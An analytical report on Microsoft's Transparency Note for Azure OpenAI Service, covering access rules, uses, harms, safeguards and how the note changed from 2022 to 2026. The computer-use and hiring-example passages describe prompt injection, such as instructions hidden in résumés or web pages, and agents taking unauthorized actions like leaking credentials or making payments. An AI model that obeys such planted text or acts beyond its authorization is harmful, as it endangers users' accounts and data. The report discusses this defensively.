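# Microsoft's Transparency Note for Azure OpenAI Service and its revisions since 2022

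## What is the Transparency Note, and why does Microsoft publish one for OpenAI's models?

The Transparency Note for Azure OpenAI is a public document in which Microsoft explains how OpenAI's models behave when organisations use them through Microsoft's cloud. It covers how the models work, which uses suit them, where they fail, and which decisions remain with the organisation that builds on them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes the GPT series of language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business, and Azure OpenAI Service lets companies and public bodies pay Microsoft to use OpenAI's models in their own software. Microsoft has since absorbed the service into a larger platform called Microsoft Foundry, which also offers models from Mistral, Meta, Cohere and others, but it has kept the Azure OpenAI name and the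 note.

### Who does what

OpenAI trains the models, Microsoft hosts them and adds safeguards, and the customer builds an application on top. "Customer" here always means the organisation that builds the application, not the people who use it. Microsoft's *Build* announcement, the 2022 post that opened the service to applicants, showcased CarMax, the largest used-car retailer in the United States. CarMax used GPT-3, through both OpenAI's own interface and Azure's, to condense 100,000 customer reviews into 5,000 short summaries, which people checked before they went on the website. Shoppers who read the summaries deal only with CarMax, but the text also depends on earlier choices by OpenAI and Microsoft.

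Although Azure OpenAI Service carries OpenAI's name, Microsoft runs it separately from OpenAI's own services. Microsoft states on its data and privacy page that it hosts the models in its own Azure environment, that they do not interact with services OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT, and that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts or the answers. Microsoft also tells customers that they are running "the same models as OpenAI", so what it adds is outside the models themselves.

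One addition is a set of content filters, which Microsoft now calls guardrails. These are classifiers that check each prompt and answer as the service processes it and block harmful material above a threshold the customer can adjust. The other is abuse monitoring, which works across many requests. Microsoft says algorithms look for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of the rules. When they find some, the system may pull a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. An AI model reviews the sample by default, and Microsoft employees step in where necessary, with a manager's approval to access the data. Some customers can get permission to opt out of human review and the storage that goes with it, but Microsoft may still run automated review.

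This division of labour is the practical reason for a Microsoft document about another company's models. A customer could learn a good deal about GPT-4 from OpenAI, but OpenAI's material would not cover Microsoft's filters, monitoring, admission rules or intended uses for the service. Transparency Notes are also company policy. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, they are part of the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that Microsoft's product teams follow when they build AI. Microsoft also requires those teams to do their own risk work on models they did not train. Under the procedure in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), they review the available information about a pre-trained model, including its limitations, and then identify, measure and manage the relevant risks. Microsoft says elsewhere that it has used its own standards to evaluate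 the models Azure sells directly. It therefore presents itself as more than a reseller, and a customer might expect the note to include some results of that work.

### From invitation to open access

Microsoft announced the service at its Ignite conference in November 2021 and admitted customers by invitation only. Virtualization Review's *New Azure OpenAI Service Offers GPT-3 Natural Language Models* (2021) reports that Microsoft wanted organisations with well-defined uses and a plan for responsible use, and that Eric Boyd, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Azure AI, promised the company would monitor how people used the service.

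At its Build conference in May 2022, Microsoft replaced the invitations with an application form. It also added Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code, and introduced a system to filter sexual, violent and hateful content and content related to self-harm. Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work for Azure AI, said the point was to gather feedback and adapt quickly, and that Microsoft was not claiming to filter everything.

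Azure OpenAI Service became generally available in January 2023. Cloud products at that stage are usually open to anyone with an account, but Microsoft still required developers to apply and describe what they intended to build. It called this rule Limited Access and applied versions of it to other sensitive products. Microsoft's general page on the scheme also lists speaker recognition, synthetic voices and the identification of faces, and gives five to ten business days as the usual time for a decision.

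Under an older version of the rule, set out in the July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*, only approved enterprise customers and partners could use the service. They had to attest to every use they planned, keep to the uses they had selected, and file another form to add one. Microsoft had sole discretion over approval. In a training unit from the same summer, *Describe Azure OpenAI's access and responsible AI policies*, Microsoft told customers to register once for experimentation and again before putting an application into production.

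Microsoft then dropped the general requirement, but the exact date is unclear. In November 2024 Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* still restricted the service to registered and approved customers. On 16 February 2025 a user of Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Efff dd (2025), in *OpenAI per Subscription*, asked whether the old form was gone, and a volunteer moderator replied that nobody needed it any more. If the moderator was right, Microsoft made the change between November 2024 and February 2025. However, in July 2025 Microsoft's general Limited Access page still listed Azure OpenAI itself among the services that needed a form. Either the page was out of date or the entry referred only to the restricted models.

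There were, and are, restricted models. By June 2026 Microsoft's position was that all Azure customers could use its models without registering, with two exceptions. A customer must apply to use a model that Microsoft has designated as Limited Access, and must apply to turn the guardrails partly or fully off or to modify abuse monitoring. Permission to weaken the safeguards is open only to customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft's log of new releases gives an idea of which models it has held back:

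| Release | Model | Access rule at release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | Registration required; earlier applicants approved for o1-preview did not need to reapply |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview | Separate application, even for customers with access to other restricted models |
| April 2025 | GPT-image-1 | Application required |
| August 2025 | gpt-5 | Registration required, but not for gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano or gpt-5-chat |
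| September 2025 | gpt-5-codex | Registration required; automatic for customers already approved for models such as gpt-5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-image-1.5 | Application required |

The exemption for the smaller GPT-5 models suggests that capability is a factor. Microsoft also seems to worry about particular kinds of action, since it has a separate form for computer-use-preview, a model that operates a mouse and keyboard.

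Until about the start of 2025, Microsoft was supposed to assess each customer's stated purpose before granting access, and the note was background reading for that review. Most models no longer require the review, so a new customer can start building without describing the plan to anyone, and Microsoft relies more on the written guidance and the binding terms. The April 2026 copy of the note still contains wording that looks like a leftover from the registration paperwork. In it, Microsoft allows customers to generate training data for other models only for their "permitted use case(s) under this form", although the note is a web page with no form on it.

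### When the note first appeared

The first Transparency Note on Azure OpenAI is usually dated to 2022, and Microsoft's announcement supports that date. In a post from its Build conference, Microsoft says it is providing customers with design guidelines and "a transparency note describing the limits, intended uses and characteristics of the service". The post refers back to the launch at Ignite 2021 and announces the preview that came before general availability in January 2023. It must therefore date from May 2022, when the only Build conference between those two events took place.

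Microsoft's 2024 report lists the note among resources the company published in 2023, which could mislead readers about when it first appeared. A note already existed by May 2022, so the report most likely refers to a revised version.

Microsoft was offering a Transparency Note by May 2022, when the service consisted of GPT-3, Codex and embeddings models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. The Build post does not give the note's exact publication date or original wording, and it does not rule out an earlier version for customers invited to use the service in the preceding six months. GPT-3 and Codex are still in the top row of the model table in Microsoft's April 2026 copy, above more than a dozen newer entries.

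### The idea behind Transparency Notes

Microsoft began writing Transparency Notes in 2019, about three years before Azure OpenAI got one, and had published 33 by May 2024, according to its report that year. The report describes their purpose as giving customers detailed information about platform services. Other notes cover products such as face recognition, search and video analysis.

Microsoft's Transparency Notes begin by arguing that an AI system includes the people who use it, the people it affects and the environment in which it is deployed, as well as the technology. So nobody can judge whether a system is fit for its purpose by looking at the model alone. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* gives the example of a tool that summarises text. A mistake in summarising an online article usually does little harm, but the same kind of mistake in summarising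 a doctor's notes can harm a patient, even if the model and its error rate are identical.

The argument that part of the system lies outside the product is sound, but it is also convenient for a vendor, because it places part of the cause of any failure, and part of the work of preventing one, outside the product too. Microsoft is fairly open about this. It presents the notes as a guide to the choices that "system owners" can make, and it encourages customers to share them with the people who will use or be affected by the finished application. Whether this division of responsibility is fair depends on how much customers learn about the part they did not build.

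Microsoft may be phasing out Transparency Notes. The passage on documentation in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives no updated count of them. Instead, it describes new templates for "application cards", which cover finished products, and "platform cards", which cover developer services, and reports that Microsoft has published 20 of these cards since January 2026. At least one card has replaced a note. On 17 February 2026, Microsoft retired the Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, and moved the contents to an application card. It has since issued application cards for its AI-powered security products.

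Microsoft has kept the Azure OpenAI note through these changes so far. In September 2026 it still listed Azure OpenAI among its transparency documents and still explained what a Transparency Note was. In the new Copilot card, Microsoft refers readers to the older Azure OpenAI note for the known limitations of AI-generated content. If Microsoft finishes converting its notes to cards, a platform card would be the natural replacement, because Azure OpenAI is a service for developers. The premise would probably stay the same, since the cards open with nearly the same appeal to consider the technology, the people and the environment together.

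### The documents around it

Microsoft's document names are easy to confuse. The Responsible AI Transparency Report describes the whole company's practices each year, whereas a Transparency Note covers one service. Several other documents also cover Azure OpenAI Service, and they differ mainly in the obligations they impose.

Microsoft's code of conduct is binding, and Microsoft can cut off customers that break it. Customers must, for example, test their applications continuously and tell people when output comes from an AI. The current version dates from February 2025, when Microsoft merged three earlier codes into one for all its enterprise AI services. That April, Microsoft added a section on systems that act with little human intervention. The Transparency Note was meant to explain the safeguards that the code required. The July 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI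 Service* gives a short list of these safeguards, then refers readers to the note to learn more.

The note still has some legal weight. Microsoft offers business customers some protection against copyright claims over AI output if they take certain precautions, which vary with the type of application. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* refers customers to the Transparency Note for more information about those types. A company that misclassifies its product could therefore take too few precautions and lose the protection.

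The responsible AI overview is a manual that describes four stages of work for a customer's team: identifying the harms an application might cause, measuring how often they occur, mitigating them, and preparing to operate the system once it is live. Mitigation has four levels: the choice of model, Microsoft's filters, the customer's own instructions and interface, and what the customer tells users about the system's limits. The data and privacy page is narrower, covering where prompts go, how long features keep them, and who may read them. It includes a dated log of changes to the page since June 2023.

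OpenAI publishes a system card with or near a model's release, describing the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Microsoft treats these cards as required background, or close to it. Its overview advises anyone building on GPT-4 to read OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card as well as the Transparency Note, because the card covers the model's safety problems and what OpenAI did about them before release. The note links to five more cards for the newer reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

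## What does the note tell customers to do and to avoid?

Most of the general advice in the Transparency Note follows from language models generating answers by predicting one word at a time. Microsoft explains in the April 2026 copy that the predictions depend on the prompt (the text an application sends to the model), so a customer can switch the same model from translation to classification by rewriting the prompt.

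A customer can also put examples in the prompt. Microsoft illustrates this with an assistant that turns requests into commands. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and a new request, such as a request to ask Constance whether we need some bread. A one-shot prompt adds one example of a request with the right command, and a few-shot prompt adds several, sometimes as many as 100. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters, and the customer needs far less data than training a model for the task would take. Microsoft advises customers to proofread their examples because the model may treat a mistake as intentional.

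Nothing in this process checks whether the most probable answer is true. This helps explain why so many of the uses Microsoft recommends restrict the subject or give the model a document to work from.

### Intended uses

Microsoft's intended uses for text models include chatbots, search, question answering, summaries, writing assistance, code generation and data analysis, but the conditions are tight. A chatbot should draw its answers from trusted documents, such as a company's technical support files, and take only "scoped questions". Search and question-answering tools should produce only what the source documents support. A summariser should handle topics that the customer has built into the application, such as call transcripts or product reviews, not whatever a user pastes in. Writing tools can help with proposals and reports, and other tools can help journalists, but neither can be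 a general content generator.

Microsoft restricts code and data analysis less. It sets no topic limits on converting code between programming languages or sorting customer feedback by sentiment, perhaps because these tasks already limit what the model can write.

A general assistant in the style of ChatGPT would not meet most of these conditions. But Microsoft says the list is not comprehensive, so a use that isn't listed may still be allowed. Phrases such as "users cannot" are also less binding than they once were, because Microsoft's code of conduct still limited customers to their registered uses in November 2024, but the current code has no such clause.

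### Uses Microsoft advises against

Microsoft has three phrases for uses that concern it, but does not define any of them. The note includes an additional list for models that operate a mouse and keyboard.

| Wording in the note | Use | Exception or safeguard in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Not suitable | Letting users generate content on any topic | None |
| Not suitable | Supplying current, accurate facts where accuracy is crucial | Human reviewers, or searching the customer's own documents after checking that this works |
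| Avoid | Anything that could cause significant physical or psychological injury, such as diagnosing patients | Meaningful human review |
| Avoid | Anything that could affect legal status or life opportunities, including credit, education, employment, housing and insurance | Meaningful human review |
| Avoid | Other high-stakes uses where unfair or unreliable behaviour would be very costly | Meaningful human review |
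| Carefully consider | Healthcare, medicine, finance and law | None specified |
| Carefully consider | Chatbots with a defined scope | Keeping the chatbot to a narrow subject |
| Carefully consider | All generative uses | Unspecified mitigations |

The note's warnings do not form a clear scale of strictness. Microsoft calls the models "not suitable" for factual uses but accepts such uses under certain conditions. All three "avoid" entries end with the same sentence about human review reducing the risk. Healthcare appears under both "avoid" and "carefully consider", presumably depending on how directly the application affects a patient. The phrase "all generative use cases" covers nearly everything these models do.

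The code of conduct turns part of this advice into a binding condition. The note recommends avoiding applications that may affect a person's legal or financial position, job opportunities or human rights, or that may cause physical or psychological harm, but the code allows them as long as their decisions have appropriate human oversight. The code bans some other uses outright, including inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices, romantic chatbots, and simulating a politician's voice even with the politician's consent.

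A catch-all clause in the code prohibits scenarios in which the system is likely to generate "undesired content due to limitations ...". The code doesn't prohibit open-ended generation by name, but Microsoft says in the note that it is more likely to produce offensive or harmful text. Microsoft could therefore arguably use the clause against a carelessly built general chatbot.

Microsoft applies similar criteria to its own work. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a central team gives extra review to projects that could affect legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. The team received more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026. Nearly 30% were custom systems for Microsoft's customers, and about a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences. Microsoft evidently does not treat these fields as off limits,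 so "avoid" in the note probably means something closer to "do not do this without a serious review", which a customer building alone has to organise itself.

### The harms

Microsoft traces many of the possible harms to the text and images used in training, which contain society's biases. The first harm it lists is unfair allocation of opportunities. For example, a résumé-screening system could withhold jobs from one gender if its training data came from an industry with few people of that gender. Because the models learned mainly from English, they also perform worse in other languages, and may do worse with less common varieties of English than with standard American English.

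Microsoft illustrates stereotyping with the translation of "He is a nurse" and "She is a doctor" into Turkish, which does not mark gender, and back into English. Many translation systems return "She is a nurse" and "He is a doctor". For demeaning content, Microsoft gives only a general example, in which an open-ended generator with poor safeguards insults a group of people.

Groups can also appear too often, too rarely or not at all. In the note's example, a system that flags the word "gay" as potentially harmful may block legitimate images by or about gay people. A customer who tightens the filters in response to complaints about offensive output could make this problem worse.

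An innocent request can produce offensive content. For example, a prompt for the New York skyline with clouds and airplanes might produce an image that recalls the attacks of 11 September 2001. Disinformation is usually intentional, as when someone asks for a picture of a political leader doing something violent or sexual. The models can also produce plausible but false statements. Microsoft warns that they may misrepresent even a trusted source, and that Azure OpenAI does not check facts that customers or users supply.

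These examples illustrate the harms well, but they are poor evidence about the product. The translation example is about translation systems in general, and the résumé example describes a system trained on résumés, which is not how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Microsoft does not say how often any current model produces these harms.

### Who reduces the risks

Microsoft's main contribution is the guardrails, which Microsoft says check by default for hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material such as song lyrics, and attempts by users to override an application's instructions. When they block a request, the service returns an error that names the category. These categories should catch some demeaning and offensive text, but they don't cover false answers or tools that work badly in a particular language, such as Polish.

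The customer has to deal with most of the rest, and Microsoft has practical suggestions:

- **Prompts.** Show the model what a good answer looks like, and keep it on topic. A mathematics chatbot, for example, can have instructions to decline everything else.
- **Data.** Give the model reliable documents to answer from. Retrieving trusted documents makes false answers less likely, though Microsoft says it cannot eliminate them.
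- **Security.** Treat outside material with suspicion, because it may contain instructions aimed at the model. Microsoft recommends logging what goes in and out, separating user input from the application's own instructions, and giving the model as little access to other systems as possible.
- **Limits.** Restrict the length and structure of inputs and outputs, the number of requests, and who can send them.
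- **Review.** Remind people to check the output before they share it.

The last suggestion covers the widest range of harms, but it is the easiest to do badly, because a reminder does not give people the time or knowledge to check an answer.

### Fine-tuning

Customers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Microsoft recommends this for teaching a style or format, handling unusual cases that would not fit in a prompt, or getting a cheaper model to do the work of a larger one. It advises against relying on fine-tuning alone to add knowledge from a new field or when the facts change often.

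A fine-tuned model can absorb stereotypes from the new data and amplify them. If all the examples are about sport, it may get worse at everything else. It may also repeat training examples word for word, so Microsoft holds customers responsible for removing personal information before training. Its behaviour can become harder to explain. If the customer trains the model with a system message (the standing instructions an application gives a model) but leaves it out of the live application, the model may behave as it did before fine-tuning.

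Microsoft runs automatic safety checks before and after fine-tuning, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, the service scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. Customers pay nothing for a job that fails either check, and they cannot change the thresholds, regardless of their filter settings elsewhere.

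This can block people who have good reasons for using harmful text. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, Ayala (2025) described an organisation that already had approval to modify its content filters. The automatic check rejected the violent examples the organisation needed to train a classifier. Microsoft's code of conduct lets customers use otherwise prohibited content to fine-tune safety systems. If the classifier was a safety system, the check blocked data that the code allows.

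The checks also cover only four kinds of content. They would not detect a model that could no longer handle any topic except sport, or one that reproduced a customer's private records. Microsoft leaves those tests to the customer and recommends comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

### An example: summarising job applications

Suppose an employer wants a tool that condenses each job application to half a page for its recruiters. The note lists summarising documents on a fixed topic as an intended use, but it also lists affecting someone's access to employment as a use to avoid. The tool falls under both, and the note does not explain which takes priority.

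Under Microsoft's code of conduct, an employer that uses Azure OpenAI to summarize job applications cannot let the tool reject applicants without appropriate human oversight, but the code does not define "appropriate". A recruiter who reads only the summaries may miss something important that the model left out, so it would be safer to show the full application beside the summary. The code also forbids inferring a person's race, religion or specific age, so the tool should not work out an applicant's age from a graduation date.

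For the rest of the work, Microsoft's responsible AI overview provides a four-stage method that closely matches a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the first stage, the employer would list possible harms, have testers try to provoke them, and rank them by frequency and severity. Summaries that omit or invent a qualification would probably rank high, as would worse summaries for people who write in a second language. Because applicants supply the text, one could also hide an instruction in a file that tells the model to recommend them.

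*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) tested this kind of tool for bias by changing résumés to suggest applicants of a different race or gender, then comparing the summaries on automated measures. Gender made almost no difference, but race affected the summaries from every model except Command-R, although the effects were modest overall. For Mixtral 8x7B, an average of 16.76% of the tests showed a significant difference by race. Command-R and Mixtral are not OpenAI models, so the results are limited direct evidence about Azure OpenAI. They do suggest that an employer who tested only for the gender bias in Microsoft's résumé example could miss a larger problem. The paper also found some indication that smaller models were more prone to these differences, which matters to anyone choosing a small model to save money.

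In the second stage, measurement, the employer would prepare applications likely to trigger each harm, run them through the tool, and count the failures using a written definition. For racial bias, it could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. Microsoft advises measuring by hand first and automating later, while still checking samples manually. Azure OpenAI includes an evaluation tool that can check an answer's factual accuracy against an expert's version, but Microsoft says the evaluation tool has no measures for risk and safety.

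In the third stage, the employer would try to reduce the failures it had found, then measure again. It could compare several models and check whether the guardrails block legitimate applications, such as one from someone who has worked with victims of violence. The prompt could require summaries to use fixed headings and cite the passage that supports each statement. If tests showed that the tool often got dates wrong, the interface could highlight dates for recruiters to verify, as Microsoft suggests for numbers. Recruiters would also need to know about these weaknesses and be able to correct a summary.

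In the last stage, operation, the employer would start with a small group of recruiters, give them a button for reporting bad summaries, and keep a way to withdraw the tool quickly. Microsoft also suggests opening feedback channels to the public where applicable, which seems important here because a rejected applicant may be the only person with a reason to look for mistakes in a summary.

### What counts as good performance?

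Under Microsoft's loose definition, an application performs well if it behaves "as you and your users expect", which includes not producing harmful output. Microsoft considers accuracy alone too narrow a test because two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is.

There is a good case for this, because an error rate for summarising news articles would give the employer little idea of the error rate for job applications, and a different prompt could change the result. Microsoft tells customers on its developer blog that "Benchmarks are not enough", because a model that leads a public ranking may still do badly with their data and users. It also says in the note for its safety evaluation tools that customers should run their own risk evaluations, even on models it has already evaluated.

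But the definition also lets Microsoft publish a long document about performance without giving any error rates. A customer cannot learn from the note whether GPT-4.1 invents facts more often than GPT-5, or how much worse either is in Turkish. The note gives no figure even where it cautions about elevated risks in GPT-5.4.

Microsoft has been more precise about other products. In *Use cases for Speech to text*, the 2024 Transparency Note for its speech recognition service, the main measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. A new model must improve on the current one by at least 5% in relative terms, for example by cutting the rate from 10% to 9.5%. That note does not give the actual rates either, and transcription is easier to score than generated text because it usually has a right answer. But Microsoft's safety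 evaluation tools do report a kind of error rate for generated text, called the "defect rate", which is the share of test cases whose severity exceeds a chosen threshold.

Publishing some results is also normal practice. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) analysed ten model cards, the documents that developers commonly publish with AI models. All ten had information about the quality of the data, the training or testing process, or the results. The sample was small, and half of it came from cards that earlier studies had praised. Reporting results is also easier in a model card than in a note that covers more than 20 models, though a comparison would help customers most in such a note.

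Customers can find some comparisons elsewhere on Microsoft's platform, in Foundry's leaderboards, which are still in preview and rank models by quality, safety, speed and cost. Liu (2025) announced the safety rankings in June 2025 in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*. Microsoft turns off the guardrails, sends each model a standard set of harmful requests, and reports how often it complies. The requests are direct, without tricks to get around a refusal. The scores therefore help customers choose a model, but they do not show how much harmful text would get through the service in normal use. None of the rankings covers summarising documents, so they would not help the employer much.

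The note's definition of performance has another weakness that better figures would not fix. It refers to what "you and your users" expect, and the users of the employer's tool are its recruiters. They could be happy with short, fluent summaries that consistently undersell some applicants. At the start of the note, Microsoft asks customers to consider the people affected by the system, who include those applicants, but the definition leaves out their expectations.

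## How has the text changed as models were added?

Two full copies of the Transparency Note, stored in April 2025 and April 2026, show how Microsoft has revised it. The older copy comes from an unofficial mirror of Microsoft's documentation, so it is evidence of little beyond the wording. Its contents fit its date, since it covers GPT-image-1, which Microsoft released on Azure in April 2025, but not o3-pro or codex-mini, which followed in June.

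The record before April 2025 is much less complete. Microsoft's release log shows when customers could first use each model, but not when the note began to cover it.

### Release dates and coverage dates

The release dates below come mostly from Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* and a later edition of the same log. The last column gives the earliest dated evidence that the note covered the model, though Microsoft could have added the model to the note long before then.

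| Model | Reached Azure | Earliest evidence of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and Codex | November 2021 and May 2022 | May 2022 announcement |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 (preview) | April 2025 copy |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2023 (public preview) | April 2025 copy |
| Whisper | September 2023 (public preview) | April 2025 copy |
| DALL·E 3 | November 2023 (public preview) | April 2025 copy |
| GPT-4 Turbo with Vision | December 2023 (public preview) | April 2025 copy |
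| GPT-4o | May 2024; real-time audio in October 2024 | April 2025 copy |
| o1 and o3-mini | December 2024 and January 2025 | April 2025 copy |
| computer-use-preview | March 2025 | April 2025 copy |
| GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-image-1 | April 2025 | April 2025 copy |
| o3-pro and codex-mini | June 2025 | April 2026 copy |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | April 2026 copy |
| Deep research models and gpt-oss-120b | Not in the release log | April 2026 copy |

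The two-year gap for GPT-4 is probably due to missing copies of the note rather than a delay by Microsoft. For example, when Microsoft announced the preview of GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, it linked to the note as reading on responsible AI. This suggests that the note already covered models that analyse images, but the link alone doesn't prove it.

Release dates are sometimes unclear. In January 2023, Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service expands access* named DALL·E 2 among the models that businesses could apply to use, but the log does not record DALL·E 2's public preview until April.

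Microsoft can update the note quickly. The April 2025 copy already included four models from that month. But the April 2026 table omits Sora, a video generator that Microsoft had offered in preview since May 2025, and GPT-image-1.5, which it released in December 2025.

### Images

DALL·E was OpenAI's earlier family of models for making pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft added new kinds of harm to the note to cover image models. Alongside its example of biased résumé screening, Microsoft warns that people could generate pictures in the style of a known artist, which might affect the artist's opportunities or the value of their work. As an example of stereotyping, it says that a model given the prompt "Fatherless children" might show only Black children. It also lists public protests and political change among the possible consequences of fake pictures of political leaders.

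Microsoft had removed DALL·E from the model table by April 2026 but kept most of the warnings about it. In 2025 it introduced the "Fatherless children" example with the words "With DALL·E". A year later it had dropped those words but kept the example. It had also removed DALL·E from the disinformation warning, leaving only GPT-image-1 named.

Microsoft removed one limitation from the note, that DALL·E could not consistently produce readable text. This makes sense because Microsoft describes GPT-image-1 as a model that "reliably renders text". However, a model that can produce images of legible placards or newspaper headlines is also more useful to someone faking a political event.

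GPT-image-1 can also edit existing pictures. In July 2025 Microsoft added a setting that controls how closely the result follows the original, and suggested using it to preserve facial features or to combine several people's faces in one image. The disinformation warning in the 2026 text still describes only a user who asks for a picture of a leader, not one who starts from a real photograph, which seems more worrying.

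Microsoft introduced some image safeguards outside the note. Microsoft says that in November 2023 it began attaching a digital credential to DALL·E images that identifies them as AI-generated. The credential helps only if someone checks it or an application displays it. DALL·E 3 also rewrites users' prompts, partly to reduce bias.

### Vision and face blurring

Vision models accept images, so the people at risk include anyone who appears in a customer's photographs. Microsoft warns that GPT-4 vision models could identify a person's behaviour and patterns in ways that harm their life opportunities. The models might also make false assumptions from parts of an image, or reinforce misinformation that a user includes in the prompt. In the 2026 text, Microsoft still attributes these risks to "GPT-4 vision models", although a table in the same text lists GPT-5 as accepting images too.

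Microsoft's most concrete protection is to blur faces before the model receives the picture. Feyisetan (2023) described this in *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision on Azure OpenAI Service*, shortly before the public preview. Blurring was meant to stop the model from identifying people by their faces, but Feyisetan acknowledged that the model could still identify some people from other clues. For instance, it may infer who a famous athlete is from their team jersey and number.

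Blurring also makes a model less useful for some harmless tasks. In *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025), a customer reported that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini would describe a person's posture but not their expression. The same models could describe the expression when the customer used them through OpenAI's own service. A moderator from Microsoft's external staff replied that Azure blurs faces before analysis and that customers cannot turn this off.

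Azure can therefore give quite different results from OpenAI even if, as Microsoft claims, it offers "the same models as OpenAI." A customer who tests an application through OpenAI and then moves it to Azure could lose a feature even though the model hasn't changed. This feature might have violated Microsoft's code of conduct anyway, since the code bans inferring emotions from faces.

The moderator also referred De Angeli to the Transparency Note. The note has separate tabs for different types of model, and neither copy of its text tab mentions blurring. Microsoft may have described blurring under another tab in May 2025, but the moderator's reply does not show when it first did so.

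### Audio and very long inputs

Whisper converts speech to text and can translate speech only into English. Microsoft warns that background noise, overlapping speakers, accents, unusual vocabulary and poor recordings can make the transcripts worse, and advises customers to specify the language.

GPT-4o's real-time audio models listen and reply aloud, which brings additional limitations. They may speak with a non-native accent when translating into another language, and they perform less well in noisy places. Both limitations matter for some of the uses Microsoft suggested at launch, such as customer support and live translation. The 2026 text repeats them almost unchanged, but refers more generally to "GPT realtime" models instead of the 2025 preview version.

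Microsoft is more specific about audio quality in its release log than in the note. In December 2025 it said that a new transcription model had about half the word error rate of its predecessor on English tests and cut "hallucinations on silence" by up to four times. This means the older model sometimes produced text when nobody was talking. A hospital or court would want to know that, but the closest the note comes is the phrase "insertion errors".

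Microsoft gives even less detail about GPT-4.1's ability to take up to one million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. That is almost eight times the limit of GPT-4 Turbo, which was released in preview in November 2023 and could take 128,000. Microsoft warns that system behaviour and risks may differ with such long inputs and asks customers to test thoroughly, but it doesn't say what might go wrong. Good results on ten pages may not carry over to a thousand, so a sensible customer would at least test documents as long as the ones it plans to use.

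GPT-4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, each have a row in the 2026 table, but the text tab doesn't discuss their risks separately. By contrast, Microsoft wrote a subsection on reasoning models when it added o1 and o3-mini to the note.

### Computer use

The largest new safety passage outside the material on reasoning models covers the computer-use model. A customer gives this model a written instruction, such as to fill in a support form. From the second turn on, the model receives a screenshot and returns mouse and keyboard commands, which a separate tool converts into commands the computer can execute.

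In its April 2025 guidance on computer use, Microsoft already told customers to avoid irreversible or highly consequential actions, such as deleting important files, making payments or sending emails that might reach the wrong person. It recommended evaluating the model only in isolated containers without sensitive data, and warned that the model might take high-risk actions without explicit permission. But this guidance did not mention that someone might deliberately trick the model.

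By April 2026 Microsoft had added a prominent warning that malicious or confusing instructions on a web page or desktop, or the model's own errors, could lead it to execute unintended commands. These could compromise browsers, computers and any personal or financial accounts the model can access. Microsoft gives downloading malware, leaking credentials and making fraudulent payments as examples, and recommends using virtual machines with no access to sensitive data or critical resources.

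The danger is that the model has to read the screen to do its job, and a stranger may have written some of what is there. If a web page includes an instruction to send a password somewhere, the model receives it in the same screenshot as the form it is supposed to complete. Microsoft now tells developers to treat every screenshot as untrusted.

Microsoft already knew about attacks hidden in outside material by May 2024, when it introduced filters called Prompt Shields that were meant to stop these and other attacks. The April 2025 note also recommended precautions against malicious instructions in retrieved data, but it put them in its general advice, where someone building a computer-use tool could easily have missed them.

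Microsoft did not revise the list of uses to match the new warning. In both copies, the list says that computer use for web tasks "operates only within authorized workflows and domains". Further down, the Transparency Note says the model "may perform actions without explicit authorization". The first statement makes sense only as a description of what the customer's application should enforce, because Microsoft clearly does not think the model can guarantee those limits.

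The warning also appears under only one model's name, and that model was still in preview in April 2026. Newer general-purpose models have similar abilities, and Microsoft promotes GPT-5.5 partly for its better accuracy at using computers. A customer who builds a computer-use tool on GPT-5.5 faces the same danger from hostile web pages.

### What else changed between the two copies

The table of models grew from 13 rows to 17. Microsoft removed DALL·E and added rows for the GPT-5 series, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gpt-oss-120b, the GPT-Realtime series and two deep research models. It also added o3-pro and codex-mini to existing rows.

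Deep research models are versions of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models that break a broad question into smaller ones, search the web several times, and write a report with citations. Microsoft suggests using them, with adequate human oversight, to review hundreds of papers, propose experiments, or help executives plan ten years ahead. It also advises customers to make sure users review the reports, validate the sources, and check for copyrighted material.

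These uses are much more ambitious than the older ones and don't fit well with some of the older text. Microsoft still says the service has no information about events after its training date, which is not true of a tool that searches the web. Microsoft also still limits search to trusted documents.

Microsoft's product names also changed. "Content filtering" became "Guardrails (previously content filters)", and a "fully managed AI service" became a "fully managed Foundry Tool". The old name for the filters remains in at least one passage, a caution about GPT-5.4.

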